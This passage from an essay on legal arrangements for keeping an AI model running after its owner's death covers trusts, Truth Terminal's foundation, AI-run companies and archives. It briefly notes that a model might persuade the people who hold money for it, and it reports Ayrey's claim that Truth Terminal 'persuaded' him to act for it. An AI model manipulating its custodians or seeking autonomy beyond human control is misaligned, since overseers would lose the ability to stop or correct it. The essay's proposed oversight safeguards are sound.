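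*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an agent cut off from its principal should lose its authority when its credential expires or when it breaches a "call-home" clause. The woman can add a simple version of this to her trust as an eighth paragraph of the sample clause.

> 8. The Model shall have no access to the fund or to any means of payment. It shall stop unless a human officer of my trustee renews its permission to run every three months. My trustee shall stop it whenever the law requires, and for 90 days if the developer or the enforcer warns in writing of serious danger to people. After such a warning it may run again only if an independent engineer advises that it is safe. Stopping the Model under this paragraph is not a breach of trust. My trustee shall keep the stored copies unless the law forbids it.

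The three-month renewal means that a neglected machine stops instead of running unattended. The independent engineer is needed because a developer might call an old model dangerous in order to sell a new one. The paragraph can't do much about a model that persuades the people in charge of it, because a model that can influence someone with a bank account doesn't need its own.

### Truth Terminal

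The best-known attempt to hold assets for an AI is an example of this. Andy Ayrey looked after a cryptocurrency wallet for Truth Terminal, a chatbot he created that posts on social media. Ayrey said in the Collective Intelligence Project interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the model "has persuaded me" to take actions for it. He also chooses among the model's possible outputs, so it is far from autonomous.

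Ayrey first planned to move the wallet to a "trust or similar", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Until then, the law treated the holdings as his personal property, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. In January 2025 he instead announced a foundation, which manages the wallets and the intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes the foundation as a short-term solution, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. No such entity appears to have replaced the foundation.

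The foundation shows that an ordinary legal body run by people can hold money for an AI's projects. It is a poor guide to endowments because it sold part of its holding of one joke cryptocurrency and used some of the proceeds to buy another. It also plans to support the model's "self-improvement", so the safety objection applies more strongly to it than to a trust that must keep one file unchanged.

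### Other ways to the same end

A charity or an archive suits a model that scholars may want. It would have the tax relief and public enforcement that a private trust lacks. But the woman would have to give up private use, and the curators might one day decide to give the space to another model.

A company can own a server and exist indefinitely, but its shareholders can vote to close it. Lawyers have looked for ways to do without shareholders. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) recounts Bayern's argument that an autonomous system could in theory set up a limited liability company under American law, and LoPucki's call for reforms to prevent this where human oversight is inadequate. The safety objection applies directly to such ownerless companies.

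Delaware is considering a more modest proposal (Fortune, 2026). An AI agent would manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company", which could own property and go to court, and one member, a person or an entity, would keep the company adequately funded. In November, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) still described a plan of this kind as something a state wanted to do. Delaware's proposal would not help the woman much, because her model has no business to manage.

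For a hosted model, Cheong prefers a contract. In a fictional example, a novelist pays the maker of an AI companion to keep it running while an adopted son is alive. Current law probably permits this, but the contract's reliability depends on the company that signs it.

The man with $200,000 might do best to deposit his weights and memory files with a library, as writers do with their letters, and ask it to keep the conversations closed for fifty years. The library won't run the model and may refuse the deposit, but he could offer a gift towards the cost.

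A trust with an end date would give the woman most of what she wants. At a steady 2% return, running the small model for 21 years takes about $340,000, compared with $1 million to run it forever. Most states already allow a trust of that length. Her friends could talk to the model for much of their remaining lives, and the weights could then go to an archive. Even with a generous reserve, she could leave her nephew more than $1 million, and he would have much less reason to sue.
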